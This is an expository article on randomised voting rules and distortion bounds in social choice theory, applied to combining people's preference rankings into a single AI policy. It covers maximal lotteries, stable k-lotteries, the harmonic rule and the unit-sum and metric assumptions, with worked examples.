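# Randomised voting rules for combining diverse human values into one AI policy when only rankings are known

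## What do rankings fail to tell?

A randomised voting rule uses people's rankings of a set of options to assign each option a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. For example, random dictatorship picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. These rules are part of social choice theory, a field shared between economics and computer science that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

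Developers of AI systems face a version of the same problem. To make a language model behave acceptably, they commonly show people two or more of its responses to one prompt, ask which is better, and train the model towards the preferred responses. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human input is often limited to these comparisons because having people write the responses themselves costs more (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, 2024). The people making the comparisons do not all agree, and fitting one model to all their judgements combines their preferences in a way that nobody has openly chosen.

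A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Someone who prefers a tactful answer to a blunt one may care a great deal or hardly at all, and would choose the same answer either way. Randomised rules are of interest here because some of them guarantee a certain fraction of the best achievable total satisfaction, however strong or weak people's preferences are.

### Options, utilities and lotteries

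The n voters are the people whose preferences count, and each ranks the same m options from best to worst. For an AI system, an option might be a single response to a prompt, a rule of conduct, or a complete way of behaving across all prompts. Each voter is assumed to have a utility for each option, which is a number for how much the voter values it, with 0 for an option worth nothing to that voter. Utilities are consistent with a ranking when no option has a higher utility than one the voter ranks above it, so options with equal utility can appear in either order. The welfare of an option is the sum of all voters' utilities for it. Dividing by n gives the average utility, which puts the options in the same order.

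A lottery is a probability distribution over the options. Its value to a voter is their expected utility, the average of their utilities weighted by the lottery's probabilities. If a voter has utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 for three options, a lottery that picks those options with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 gives that voter an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. The welfare of a lottery is the sum of all voters' expected utilities.

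In machine learning, a policy is the probability distribution from which a system draws its response to a given prompt, and language models normally do draw their responses at random. A lottery over responses is therefore already a policy for that prompt. Conitzer and colleagues add that people can rank one kind of thing while the rule returns another. Evaluators can rank individual responses, which is fairly easy, and the rule can still return a distribution over those responses. Evaluators would have trouble comparing such distributions directly.

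### Why a ranking has no scale

If a voter's utilities for three options are 3, 2 and 1, multiplying them all by a thousand doesn't change the ranking, so the ranking doesn't show how large the voter's utility scale is compared with other voters'. Changing the utilities to 3, 2.9 and 0 doesn't change the ranking either, so it doesn't show where the middle option falls between the voter's best and worst.

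A ranking of A over B over C doesn't show how close B is to A or C in value, but a voter's choices between gambles can. The voter is offered either B for certain or a gamble that yields A with probability q and C otherwise, and q is raised until the voter is indifferent. If that happens at q = 0.9, B's utility is nine tenths of the way from C's to A's. Decision analysts call this a standard gamble, and it is based on the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. No gamble can reveal the scale of a voter's utilities, because multiplying them all by a thousand would leave every choice unchanged. For this reason, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) say in *Optimal social choice functions* that the theory gives little basis for comparing utilities between people.

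Asking people for numerical utilities is possible, but Boutilier and colleagues argue that people find them hard to construct. Most people can compare and order options without much effort, they add, and ordinary choices often reveal an order without anyone having to ask. One person's "nine out of ten" also need not match another's, and anyone who sees how the numbers are summed has a reason to inflate their own.

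### One set of rankings, two different worlds

A ranking doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose 100 people rank three ways for an AI system to handle a contested moral question: give one plain verdict (A), set out the main positions (B), or decline to answer (C). Each person has one unit of utility to divide among the three.

| Voters | Ranking | Utilities for A, B, C in the first case | Utilities for A, B, C in the second case |
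|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A over B over C | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 35 | C over B over A | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 25 | B over C over A | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Welfare | | 20, 62.5, 17.5 | 40, 12.5, 47.5 |

B beats A by 60 votes to 40 and C by 65 to 35. In the first case B is also the best choice by a wide margin, because the 75 people who put it second like it as much as their favourite. In the second case those 75 people get nothing from B, so its welfare falls to 12.5, while C's is 47.5, or 3.8 times as high. The ballots are identical in both cases, so no procedure that uses only the ballots can reliably choose B in the first and C in the second.

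### Distortion

Procaccia and Rosenschein gave this kind of loss a name and a definition in 2006, as Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, recount in their survey of the work that followed. Write σ for the voters' rankings, u for a full set of utilities, W(x, u) for the welfare of option x, and p(x) for the probability that a lottery p puts on x. The distortion of p on these rankings is

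$$\mathrm{dist}(p,\sigma)\;=\;\sup_{u\ \text{consistent with}\ \sigma}\ \frac{\max_x W(x,u)}{\sum_x p(x)\,W(x,u)}$$

The numerator is the welfare of the best option, which someone who knew all the utilities would choose. The denominator is the lottery's expected welfare. The supremum is the worst case over all utilities consistent with the rankings. A value of 1 is perfect, and a value of 3 means that the lottery's expected welfare is always at least a third of the best possible. The distortion of a randomised rule is the largest value over all possible sets of rankings with m options. The same formula covers a fixed pick, which is a lottery with all its probability on one option.

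B's distortion in the example is higher than the factor of 3.8, because other utilities that fit the rankings make B look worse. Suppose the 25 people who rank B first are indifferent, with a third of a unit on each option, and the other 75 have the same utilities as in the second case. Then A has a welfare of 48.3 and B has 8.3, a ratio of 5.8, which is the highest that the rankings and the one-unit budget allow. The same calculation gives a distortion of about 4.6 for always choosing A and 4.9 for always choosing C. B therefore has the worst guarantee of the three, even though it wins every head-to-head vote.

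That depended on the one-unit budget. Without it, suppose 99 people have utilities of 1 and 0 for two options and one dissenter has 0 and 1,000,000. The dissenter's option has the higher total welfare, but the ballots show only that it lost 99 to 1. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives a similar example and notes that, with no assumptions, no rule that always picks a single option has finite distortion. A lottery can have finite distortion. Giving all m options an equal chance picks the best one with probability 1/m, which secures at least 1/m of its welfare in expectation. But this lottery ignores the ballots, and with many voters no rule can guarantee more. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) concludes that rankings give little information about welfare unless the utilities are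 restricted in some way. Researchers mostly use one of two restrictions.

### The unit-sum assumption

Under the unit-sum assumption, each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) calls work in this line the "normalized distortion framework". The assumption rules out the million-unit dissenter, since nobody can value anything at more than 1. It also means that a ranking of m options gives some information about utilities, because a voter's first choice must be worth at least 1/m to that voter and the second at most 1/2. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons people give for the assumption. It resembles giving everyone one vote. It removes the advantage of exaggerating, because multiplying all one's utilities by ten changes nothing after normalisation. It also makes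 decent bounds provable, which Aziz calls a trick of the trade. But a person whose livelihood depends on the decision counts for exactly as much as someone who barely cares about the outcome. Normalised utilities also depend on which options are available. If someone has utilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two responses, adding a duplicate of the first changes them to 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, although that person's feelings have not changed. Ge and colleagues regard sensitivity to such duplicates as a real drawback for AI, where the possible responses to a prompt are practically endless.

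### The metric assumption

The metric assumption places voters and options as points in one space and replaces a voter's utility for an option with a cost, which is the distance between them. Voters rank nearer options higher, the best option is the one with the smallest total cost, and distortion becomes the lottery's expected total cost divided by that minimum. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, require the distances to be symmetric and to obey the triangle inequality, so that going from x to y directly is never longer than going by way of z. The inequality formalises the idea that similar people have similar values, in the sense that if two voters are 0.1 apart, their costs for any option differ by at most 0.1. It also supplies the common scale that rankings lack, without a one-unit budget, because no voter's costs for x and y can differ by more than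 the distance between x and y, which is the same for everybody. The motivating cases are choosing a site for a public facility and choosing among politicians who differ on a few issues. Gkatzelis and colleagues also mention reasons for doubt, such as voters who follow their friends or who trust one candidate more than another.

Neither the unit-sum assumption nor the metric assumption implies the other. Unit-sum gives every voter the same total value, which can be divided among the options in any way. The metric assumption lets one voter have far more at stake than another, as long as the distances between voters and options satisfy the triangle inequality.

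### What a coin toss adds

An example with two options shows why a voting rule might use chance. Suppose half of n voters prefer a to b, the other half prefer b to a, and each voter's utilities sum to 1. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a case where the rule picks a, but the voters who prefer a are nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while those who prefer b have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. The total welfare is then about n/4 for a and 3n/4 for b, so the rule's choice gives only a third of the best possible welfare. Because the ballots are symmetrical, picking b could be just as bad.

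Suppose a fair coin decides between a and b. Every voter's two utilities add up to 1, so every voter expects exactly 1/2, and the expected welfare is n/2 whatever the utilities are. The best option's welfare is at most 3n/4, since half the voters give it at most 1 and the other half at most 1/2. The ratio of the best option's welfare to the coin's expected welfare is therefore at most 1.5. The coin limits the loss because whenever the utilities make one option a poor choice, they make the other a good one, and the coin picks each with probability 1/2.

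Much the same happens when voters' costs are distances in a metric space. Suppose a is at 0 and b is at 1 on a line, with half of the n voters at b and the other half at the midpoint, where they are indifferent but happen to rank a first. The total distance is 3n/4 if a is chosen and n/4 if b is chosen, again a factor of 3, and the coin reduces the expected factor to 2.

The effect grows with more options. In the 100-person example, choosing A, B or C with equal probability gives each person an expected utility of 1/3, so the expected welfare is 33.3. The highest welfare any option can reach with those rankings is 62.5, for B in the first case. The lottery's distortion is therefore 1.875, compared with 4.6 for the safest fixed pick, even though the lottery does not use the ballots.

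A lottery based on the rankings can do better than one that gives every option an equal chance. Ebadian and colleagues give an example with three voters, who rank a over b over c, b over a over c, and a over c over b. Choosing a outright can give 2.5 times less welfare than choosing b, even though two of the three voters rank a first. This happens if those two voters are indifferent among the options and the other cares only about b, so that b has a welfare of 5/3 and a has 2/3. The best lottery under unit-sum utilities puts about 0.59 on a, 0.41 on b and nothing on c, and its distortion is about 1.54. Boutilier and colleagues showed how to compute such lotteries with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The advantage of lotteries over fixed picks grows with the number of options, m. Under unit-sum utilities, the worst-case loss factor grows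 like m² for the best fixed pick and like √m for the best lottery.

All these figures hold on average over repeated draws. With the utilities that are worst for the fixed pick a, the coin lands on b half the time, which gives the best result, and on a the other half, which gives a result 3 times worse than the best. A single toss can therefore turn out as badly as the fixed pick. How much the average matters depends on what the lottery is for. A chatbot that draws again each time a user asks the same question will come close to the average over thousands of conversations. A one-off decision about which rule to write into the system gets a single draw, and people who dislike the outcome may reasonably ask whether a draw was a fair way to decide. Ebadian and colleagues also mention using the probabilities as shares of a budget or of time, which involves no chance.

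### Why total welfare, and at what price

Distortion judges a voting rule against the option with the highest total utility. This standard goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who held in the late eighteenth century that governments should maximise the sum of individual happiness. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society both follow expected utility theory, and society is indifferent whenever all individuals are, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in this theorem only encode choices between gambles, so a separate argument is needed to show that their sum measures how well people's lives go. Several more recent philosophers and economists think this step can be defended. *Fair Utilitarianism* proposes its own way of normalising utilities and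 names measuring and comparing them as a key difficulty for applications.

Boutilier and colleagues assume that people have utilities with meaningful strengths, that these can sensibly be compared between people, and that their sum should be maximised. They acknowledge that none of these assumptions holds in every setting. The assumptions are probably close enough to true when recommending a film to a group. They are much harder to defend when deciding whether an AI system should give verdicts on abortion, since many people would deny that their conviction is a quantity to trade off against a stranger's.

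*The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, by Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, calls worst-case analysis arguably too conservative and considers both of the usual assumptions restrictive. Boutilier and colleagues likewise call their worst-case model the least practical of the three they study. The binomial voting paper instead assumes that all utilities are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and measures how a rule performs on average. With two options, majority rule is then optimal for every such distribution, without any randomisation. But this assumption implies that strong feelings are no more likely on one side of a question than on the other. It fails when a small group cares intensely and a large one hardly at all, so the average-case guarantee no longer applies.

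Aziz shows that part of the guarantee survives even for someone who rejects comparisons between people. Suppose a lottery has a distortion of at most 3 under unit-sum utilities. Then no other lottery can give every voter more than three times as much utility, because its total welfare would also be more than three times as high, which the bound rules out. Multiplying a voter's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change whether one lottery gives that voter three times as much as another. The conclusion therefore holds on any scale, provided that zero still means "worth nothing" for each voter. This guarantee is weaker than the one about welfare, because it rules out only alternatives that would more than triple everyone's utility at once. Where people's first choices conflict, there may be no such alternative to rule out.

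## How is a lottery built that no option can beat?

Welfare depends on utilities, which the ballots do not contain. The votes alone are enough to apply a different standard, under which a choice is acceptable if no other option would beat it head to head. An option that a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time, is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that one may not exist. Suppose 40% of voters rank a over b over c, 35% rank b over c over a, and 25% rank c over a over b. Then 65% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a, so whichever option a rule picks, a majority prefers another.

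A lottery that picks a with probability 50%, b with 20% and c with 30% avoids the problem. If a random voter compares the result with any one option, tossing a coin when the two are the same, that option wins exactly half the time. Every set of rankings has at least one lottery that no option beats with probability above 1/2. Germain Kreweras introduced these maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in depth in 1984.

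### The head-to-head game

Two players each name an option in secret. A voter drawn at random says which of the two options they prefer, and the player who named it wins. If both players name the same option, a coin toss decides the winner. A player may choose at random, so a strategy is a lottery over the options.

Write R(x, y) for the share of voters who prefer x to y. The margin of x over y is M(x, y) = R(x, y) − R(y, x), which is 0.30 for a over b in the example, 0.50 for b over c and 0.20 for c over a. A lottery p is maximal if its expected margin over every option y is at least zero:

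$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every option } y$$

An expected margin of zero means each side wins with probability 1/2, so the condition holds exactly when no option beats p with probability above 1/2.

The proof that such a lottery exists needs only one theorem. Call one player the defender and the other the attacker, and let W(q, p) be the probability that the attacker wins with lottery q against the defender's lottery p. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers games where one player's gain is the other's loss. It implies that the defender does equally well whether they commit to a lottery before or after seeing the attacker's:

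$$\min_p\max_q W(q,p)\;=\;\max_q\min_p W(q,p)$$

On the right-hand side, the defender sees the attacker's lottery before replying. The defender can copy it, and then by symmetry each player wins with probability 1/2. The right-hand side is therefore at most 1/2, and so is the left. Hence there is a lottery p against which every attacker wins with probability at most 1/2, including an attacker who always names the same option.

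Every option with positive probability in a maximal lottery must also win exactly half the time against it. The lottery's expected margin over itself is zero, and that figure is a weighted average of its margins over the options it contains, none of which is negative, so all of them are zero. The same holds in any symmetric game of this kind, a fact that *Nash without Numbers* (2026) applies to games whose payoffs come from votes. It gives a quick check of the lottery in the example:

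| Option tested | Against a (50%) | Against b (20%) | Against c (30%) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | +0.30 × 0.2 = +0.06 | −0.20 × 0.3 = −0.06 | 0 |
| b | −0.30 × 0.5 = −0.15 | 0 | +0.50 × 0.3 = +0.15 | 0 |
| c | +0.20 × 0.5 = +0.10 | −0.50 × 0.2 = −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

We can find the lottery by requiring each option to break even against it. Option a breaks even when 0.30 × p(b) = 0.20 × p(c), and b breaks even when 0.50 × p(c) = 0.30 × p(a), so p(a), p(b) and p(c) are proportional to 5, 2 and 3. In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Oddly, this means that if a's lead over b grows, c, not a, gains probability.

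Kreweras used only the sign of each margin, so a win by one vote counted as much as a landslide. His version gives each option in the example a probability of 1/3. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, use the size of the margins, as the table does. Fishburn's definition allowed both versions.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. In the 100-person example about the contested moral question, option B beat both others, so the maximal lottery always chooses B, even though B had the worst welfare guarantee under the unit-sum assumption.

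How often the lottery has to randomise depends on how common cycles are. According to a review of 37 empirical studies cited by Brandl and colleagues, cycles are probably not widespread. But Condorcet winners become rarer as the number of options grows. In simulations with 15 voters and preferences based on distance, there was one 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. Even with up to 30 options, the lottery gave a positive probability to fewer than four on average under several models of how preferences arise.

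### Letting the defender draw more than once

With two options, the maximal lottery is majority rule. If 51% of voters prefer x to y, x gets probability 1, whereas random dictatorship would give it probability 0.51. A family of lotteries lies between these two rules.

In the modified game, the defender chooses a lottery D and draws k options from it independently. The attacker still names one option, and a random voter picks their favourite of the k + 1. A stable k-lottery is a lottery D that keeps the attacker's best chance of winning as low as possible. Yu Cheng, Zhihao Jiang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 for choosing committees of k winners. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* that independent draws from a single lottery are enough. To choose one winner, the rule draws from D once.

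A stable k-lottery holds every option to a winning probability of at most 1/(k + 1). The proof follows the earlier one with one extra step, because the game is no longer symmetric. For a given voter and option x, let r be the probability that the voter prefers x to a single draw from D. Then x beats all k draws with probability r^k, which is convex in D because r is linear in D. The attacker's winning probability is therefore convex in the defender's lottery and linear in the attacker's, so the minimax theorem still applies, and the defender may again move second and copy the attacker's lottery. All k + 1 options then come from the same lottery and are equally likely to be the voter's favourite, so the attacker wins with probability 1/(k + 1). The same option can be drawn more than once, so Charikar and colleagues attach a random number to each copy and use it to break ties, which keeps the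 count correct.

With k = 1 the bound is 1/2 and the lottery is a maximal lottery. Larger values of k require a larger majority before the rule will choose an option for certain, because putting all the probability on x satisfies the bound only if at most 1/(k + 1) of voters prefer any given rival to x. A majority is enough when k = 1, but two thirds of voters must prefer x to each rival when k = 2, and 90% when k = 9. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, works out an example where voters split 60 to 40 between two options. The maximal lottery gives the majority's option a probability of 100%, and the stable 2-lottery gives it 80%.

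The cycle shows the same shift with three options:

| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery (k = 1) | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Stable 2-lottery | 48.5% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Stable 10-lottery | 41.1% | 34.8% | 24.1% |
| Random dictatorship | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |

As k grows, each option's probability approaches its share of first choices, because only voters who prefer an option to nearly everything in the lottery are likely to prefer it to all k draws. Charikar and colleagues make this exact with their stability-representation lemma. Suppose a share s of voters prefers x to every option in some group J. Then a stable k-lottery gives J a total probability of at most 1 − s, plus an error that shrinks roughly like √(log k / k). If J contains every option except x, then s is the share of voters who rank x first, so x must receive at least that share, less the error. Since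 the probabilities and the first-choice shares both add up to 1, no option can end up far above its share either.

### A lottery that survives its own selection

Stable k-lotteries have a property called stationarity. If you draw k + 1 options from the lottery and a random voter keeps their favourite, that favourite has the same distribution as a single draw.

In the cycle with k = 1, both draws are a with probability 0.25, in which case the voter keeps a. The draws are a and b, in either order, with probability 0.20, and 65% of voters keep a, which adds 0.13. They are a and c with probability 0.30, and 40% of voters keep a, which adds 0.12. The total is 0.50, the same as a's probability in the original lottery. If the procedure starts instead from the random-dictatorship lottery of 40% for a, 35% for b and 25% for c, it raises a to 42.2% and lowers c to 22.6%.

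In the general proof, any one of the k + 1 draws is x with probability p(x). If x has positive probability, it beats the other k draws with probability exactly 1/(k + 1), for the same reason that every option in a maximal lottery wins exactly half the time. Any of the k + 1 draws could be the winner, so the winner is x with probability (k + 1) × p(x) × 1/(k + 1) = p(x). Stationarity also makes these lotteries easier to analyse when voters' costs are distances. In *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) use it to cancel terms that are hard to bound for single voters but vanish on average.

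### Choosing which part of a ranking counts

The power r^k gives high values of r most of the weight and low values almost none. Cai and colleagues replace it with any continuous, non-decreasing function g from [0, 1] to [0, 1], which they call an activation function. Let r_v(x) be the probability that voter v prefers x to one draw from the lottery D. A g-stable lottery satisfies

$$\operatorname*{average}_{v}\; g\big(r_v(x)\big)\;\le\;\int_0^1 g(t)\,dt\quad\text{for every option } x$$

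With g(t) = t the right-hand side is 1/2, and with g(t) = t^k it is 1/(k + 1), so the earlier lotteries are special cases. A function that stays low and rises steeply near 1 makes the rule depend mainly on voters' top choices, which is suitable when the lower part of a ranking is mostly noise. A gentler function also gives weight to options that many people rank second or third.

The minimax argument requires g to be convex. For other functions, Cai and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a lottery D that puts probability only on the options scoring highest against D itself. For each voter, an option drawn from D is equally likely to have any value of r between 0 and 1, so the average score of a draw is the integral of g. Every option D can draw has the highest score, so the highest score equals this integral and no option can score above it.

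Shah obtains part of this family by making the number of draws random. The lottery must then be fixed before anyone knows how many draws there will be, and averaging the lotteries computed for each number of draws does not work. In the 60 to 40 example, suppose k is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The average of the two lotteries gives the majority's option 90%. Against that lottery, the majority's option wins 42% of the time, slightly above the limit of 5/12 (41.7%).

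### What it takes to compute one

A maximal lottery can be found with a linear program that has one unknown probability per option and one inequality per rival. The program needs only the share of voters who prefer x to y, for each pair of options x and y. With 20 options there are 190 shares, and no voter has to rank all 20, because different people can judge different pairs. If the number of voters is odd and nobody reports a tie, there is only one maximal lottery.

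If the true split between two options is 51 to 49, a small sampling error in the estimated shares can reverse it and move all of the lottery's probability from one option to the other. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, where each person compares only a few AI systems. They add a penalty term to the game, which leaves a single equilibrium and limits how far an error in the shares can move it. The result is no longer exactly a maximal lottery, which is also called a von Neumann winner in their field.

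For k = 2, the game also requires data on how often each option is the favourite within each set of three. Twenty options form 1,140 such sets. Charikar and colleagues point out that developers training language models have already asked people to rank between four and nine responses at a time, which would supply this data. For large k there are too many sets to manage (20 options form 167,960 sets of 11), so it is easier to collect full rankings.

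Shah gives an algorithm for full rankings, based on a method known as multiplicative weights:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all m options.
2. For each option, compute the probability that it beats k draws from the current lottery in the eyes of a random voter. One pass through each voter's ranking is enough.
3. Multiply each option's probability by a factor that increases with this score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
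4. Repeat for N rounds and return the average of all the lotteries used.

Each option has a probability of at most 1/(k + 1) + √(ln m / 2N) of beating k draws from the returned lottery, where m is the number of options and N is the number of rounds. With 20 options, about 15,000 rounds bring the error term, √(ln m / 2N), below 0.01. A draw from any lottery beats k other draws from it with probability exactly 1/(k + 1), so this is the average score in every round. The updates ensure that no single option does much better than this over the whole run. Averaging the lotteries preserves the bound because the winning probability is convex in the lottery. For activation functions that are not convex, the averaging step fails, and Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable lottery exists but does not give a way to find it.

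### The properties of maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and they give no probability to an option if every voter ranks it below the same other option. Brandl and colleagues show that two further properties together uniquely identify maximal lotteries.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters get the same lottery, the combined group gets it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the combined margins are averages of the two groups' margins, and an average of non-negative numbers is non-negative. Composition-consistency applies to options that are adjacent in every voter's ranking, such as slight rewordings of one AI response. Adding such a variant must not change the probabilities of the other options, and the variants must divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only options. Brandl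 and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule has both properties, and that maximal lotteries are the only randomised rule that does. Their proof represents the electorate by the proportion of voters with each ranking, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the result to a finite number of voters.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why protection against copies matters. Three of five people prefer blue to red. A third option, green, is then added, and everyone ranks it directly below red. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, now awards red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Adding green has made red the winner, even though nobody prefers green to red. The maximal lottery picks blue with or without green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue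 that the standard way of training language models on human comparisons behaves like the Borda count.

This protection covers only options that every voter ranks next to each other. In the three-way cycle, if c were not available, a would beat b by 65% to 35% and get probability 1. Adding c raises b's probability from 0 to 20%, although no voter has changed their mind about a and b. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a case with three voters where adding an option raises a losing option's probability from 0 to 1/3. Two chatbot answers may look almost identical to a developer, but if some people rank a third answer between them, the protection does not apply. However, removing any option with zero probability leaves the lottery maximal.

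Stable k-lotteries with k of 2 or more keep some of these properties. They are population-consistent by the same averaging argument. Adding copies of an option also doesn't change the total probability that it and its copies receive, because they sit next to each other in every voter's ranking and their combined score doesn't depend on their order. But the copies no longer divide that total as they would if they were the only options, and a Condorcet winner with less than the required majority has to share probability with options it beats. Random dictatorship goes furthest in giving probability to such options, since an option that one voter in a million ranks first still has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen.

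## What can be guaranteed when nothing links people's values?

A lottery that no option can beat may still do badly on total welfare. In the 100-person example, the maximal lottery always picks B, but the best option can have 5.8 times B's welfare. The welfare a rule can guarantee depends on the assumptions about utilities. The weakest assumptions let voters value the options in any pattern, so two people who agree about one option may disagree about all the others.

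### With no common scale

Suppose 99 of 100 voters prefer x to y, and a rule chooses x with probability p. If only those 99 care about the outcome, expected welfare is a fraction p of the best possible. If only the dissenter cares, it is a fraction 1 − p. The smaller of these fractions is largest at p = 1/2, so the rule with the best guarantee chooses between x and y by a fair coin toss, despite the 99-to-1 vote.

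The argument extends to m options whenever each is somebody's favourite. The probabilities add up to 1, so the lottery must give at least one option a probability of 1/m or less. If only the voters who rank that option first care about the outcome, and they value no other option, the lottery achieves at most 1/m of the best possible welfare. Picking an option uniformly at random always achieves at least that share, so no rule can guarantee more.

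Small electorates are an exception. With five voters and 1,000 options, random dictatorship gives each voter at least a one-in-five chance of getting their favourite, so expected welfare is at least a fifth of the best possible.

### Fixed choices under the unit-sum assumption

The unit-sum assumption makes the number of votes matter again. Anshelevich and colleagues show that plurality, which picks the option with the most first choices, then has a distortion of at most m² with m options. If there are n voters, at least n/m of them rank the winner first. Each of those voters values it at 1/m or more, so its welfare is at least n/m². No voter can value any option above 1, so no option's welfare exceeds n, which is at most m² times the winner's.

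No deterministic rule can do better than order m². Suppose half the voters rank y second and the other half rank z second. Each of the remaining m − 2 options is ranked first by the same number of voters, all from just one of the two halves.

- If the rule picks y, the voters who rank y second may care only about their first choices, while the others divide their unit equally between their first choice and z. Then y is worth nothing and z is worth n/4.
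- If the rule picks a first-choice option x whose supporters rank y second, those supporters may be indifferent among all m options, with everyone else's utilities as before. Then x is worth n/(m − 2) × 1/m, and z is still worth at least n/4.

The ratio in the second case is at least m(m − 2)/4, which is 20 for ten options. Swapping y and z covers the remaining choices.

### Why no lottery does better than order √m

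Suppose 1,000 voters in ten groups of 100 rank 100 options. Each group has a different favourite, which all its members rank first, and the other options follow in any order. A lottery cannot give each of the ten favourites more than a 10% chance, so at least one gets 10% or less.

Suppose the 100 voters who favour a value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 900 voters are indifferent and value every option at 1/100. Option a has a welfare of 100 + 9 = 109. The lottery picks a with probability at most 0.1, so its expected welfare is at most 100 × 0.1 + 9 = 19. Option a's welfare is therefore at least 5.7 times the lottery's.

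With √m groups of n/√m voters, the same construction gives

$$\frac{\text{best welfare}}{\text{expected welfare}}\;\ge\;\frac{n/\sqrt m}{2n/m}\;=\;\frac{\sqrt m}{2}$$

The ballots are the same whichever group cares, so a voting rule cannot use them to identify that group. Boutilier and colleagues proved a lower bound of √m/3 in 2015, and Ebadian and colleagues observe that the same analysis gives √m/2.

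### The harmonic rule

Boutilier and colleagues also proposed a simple lottery that comes close to this limit. Each voter gives 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third and so on. With probability 1/2, the harmonic rule picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks an option with probability proportional to its points. If H_m stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, the points add up to nH_m, and an option with score s has probability

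$$p=\frac{1}{2m}+\frac{s}{2nH_m}$$

The rule can be run without counting points, by drawing one voter at random and then drawing a position in that voter's ranking with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With three options, the chances of taking the voter's first, second and third choice are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

The 100-person example compares the rules in two cases. In the first, the 75 people who rank B second like it as much as their favourite, and in the second they get nothing from it. The last column gives the worst ratio over all unit-sum utilities that fit the rankings.

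| Choice | A | B | C | Best welfare ÷ expected welfare, first case | Second case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 3.80 | 5.8 |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 25% | 35% | 2.10 | 1.33 | 2.10 |
| Uniform pick | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.88 | 1.43 | 1.88 |
| Harmonic rule | 33.0% | 33.7% | 33.3% | 1.87 | 1.43 | 1.87 |

The harmonic scores are 60 for A, 62.5 for B and 60.8 for C, so the rule picks each option with nearly equal probability here. Random dictatorship does worse because it ignores second choices, which make up most of B's support.

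This weakness grows with the number of options. Suppose everyone ranks x second, first choices are spread evenly over the other m − 1 options, and each voter splits their unit equally between their first choice and x. Then x has welfare n/2, but random dictatorship never picks it and has an expected welfare of n/(2(m − 1)). The ratio is m − 1, which is about the worst ratio a uniform pick can have. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show in *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules* that the worst ratio for random dictatorship is of order m√m, so with many options a uniform pick has the better guarantee.

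The harmonic rule avoids this because each of its two halves works well where the other does poorly. Let a be the best option and w its welfare per voter.

1. A voter who ranks a in position r values it at no more than 1/r, because the r options from the top down to a are each worth at least as much and together worth at most 1. So a's score is at least its welfare, and the rule gives a a probability of at least w/(2H_m). It secures at least that fraction of the best welfare.
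2. The uniform half contributes an expected welfare of at least n/(2m), which is a fraction 1/(2mw) of the best.
3. The fraction in step 1 rises with w and the one in step 2 falls. They are equal at w = √(H_m/m), where each is 1/(2√(mH_m)). The distortion is therefore at most 2√(mH_m).

H_m grows like the logarithm of m, so this bound is of order √(m log m). For 100 options it comes to about 46.

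### The Stable Lottery Rule

Boutilier and colleagues also built a more intricate rule with distortion of order at most √m log* m, where log* m is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from m, to reach 1 or less. This factor grows extremely slowly, and Ebadian and colleagues removed it with the Stable Lottery Rule. With probability 1/2, this rule also picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise it draws a committee of √m options from a stable lottery over committees and picks one member at random. The lottery is stable if, for every option, the average number of voters who prefer that option to every member of the committee is less than n/√m. The stable k-lotteries described earlier can be used instead, with k = √m. If the committee consists of k independent draws from such a lottery D, picking a member at random is the same as drawing once from D.

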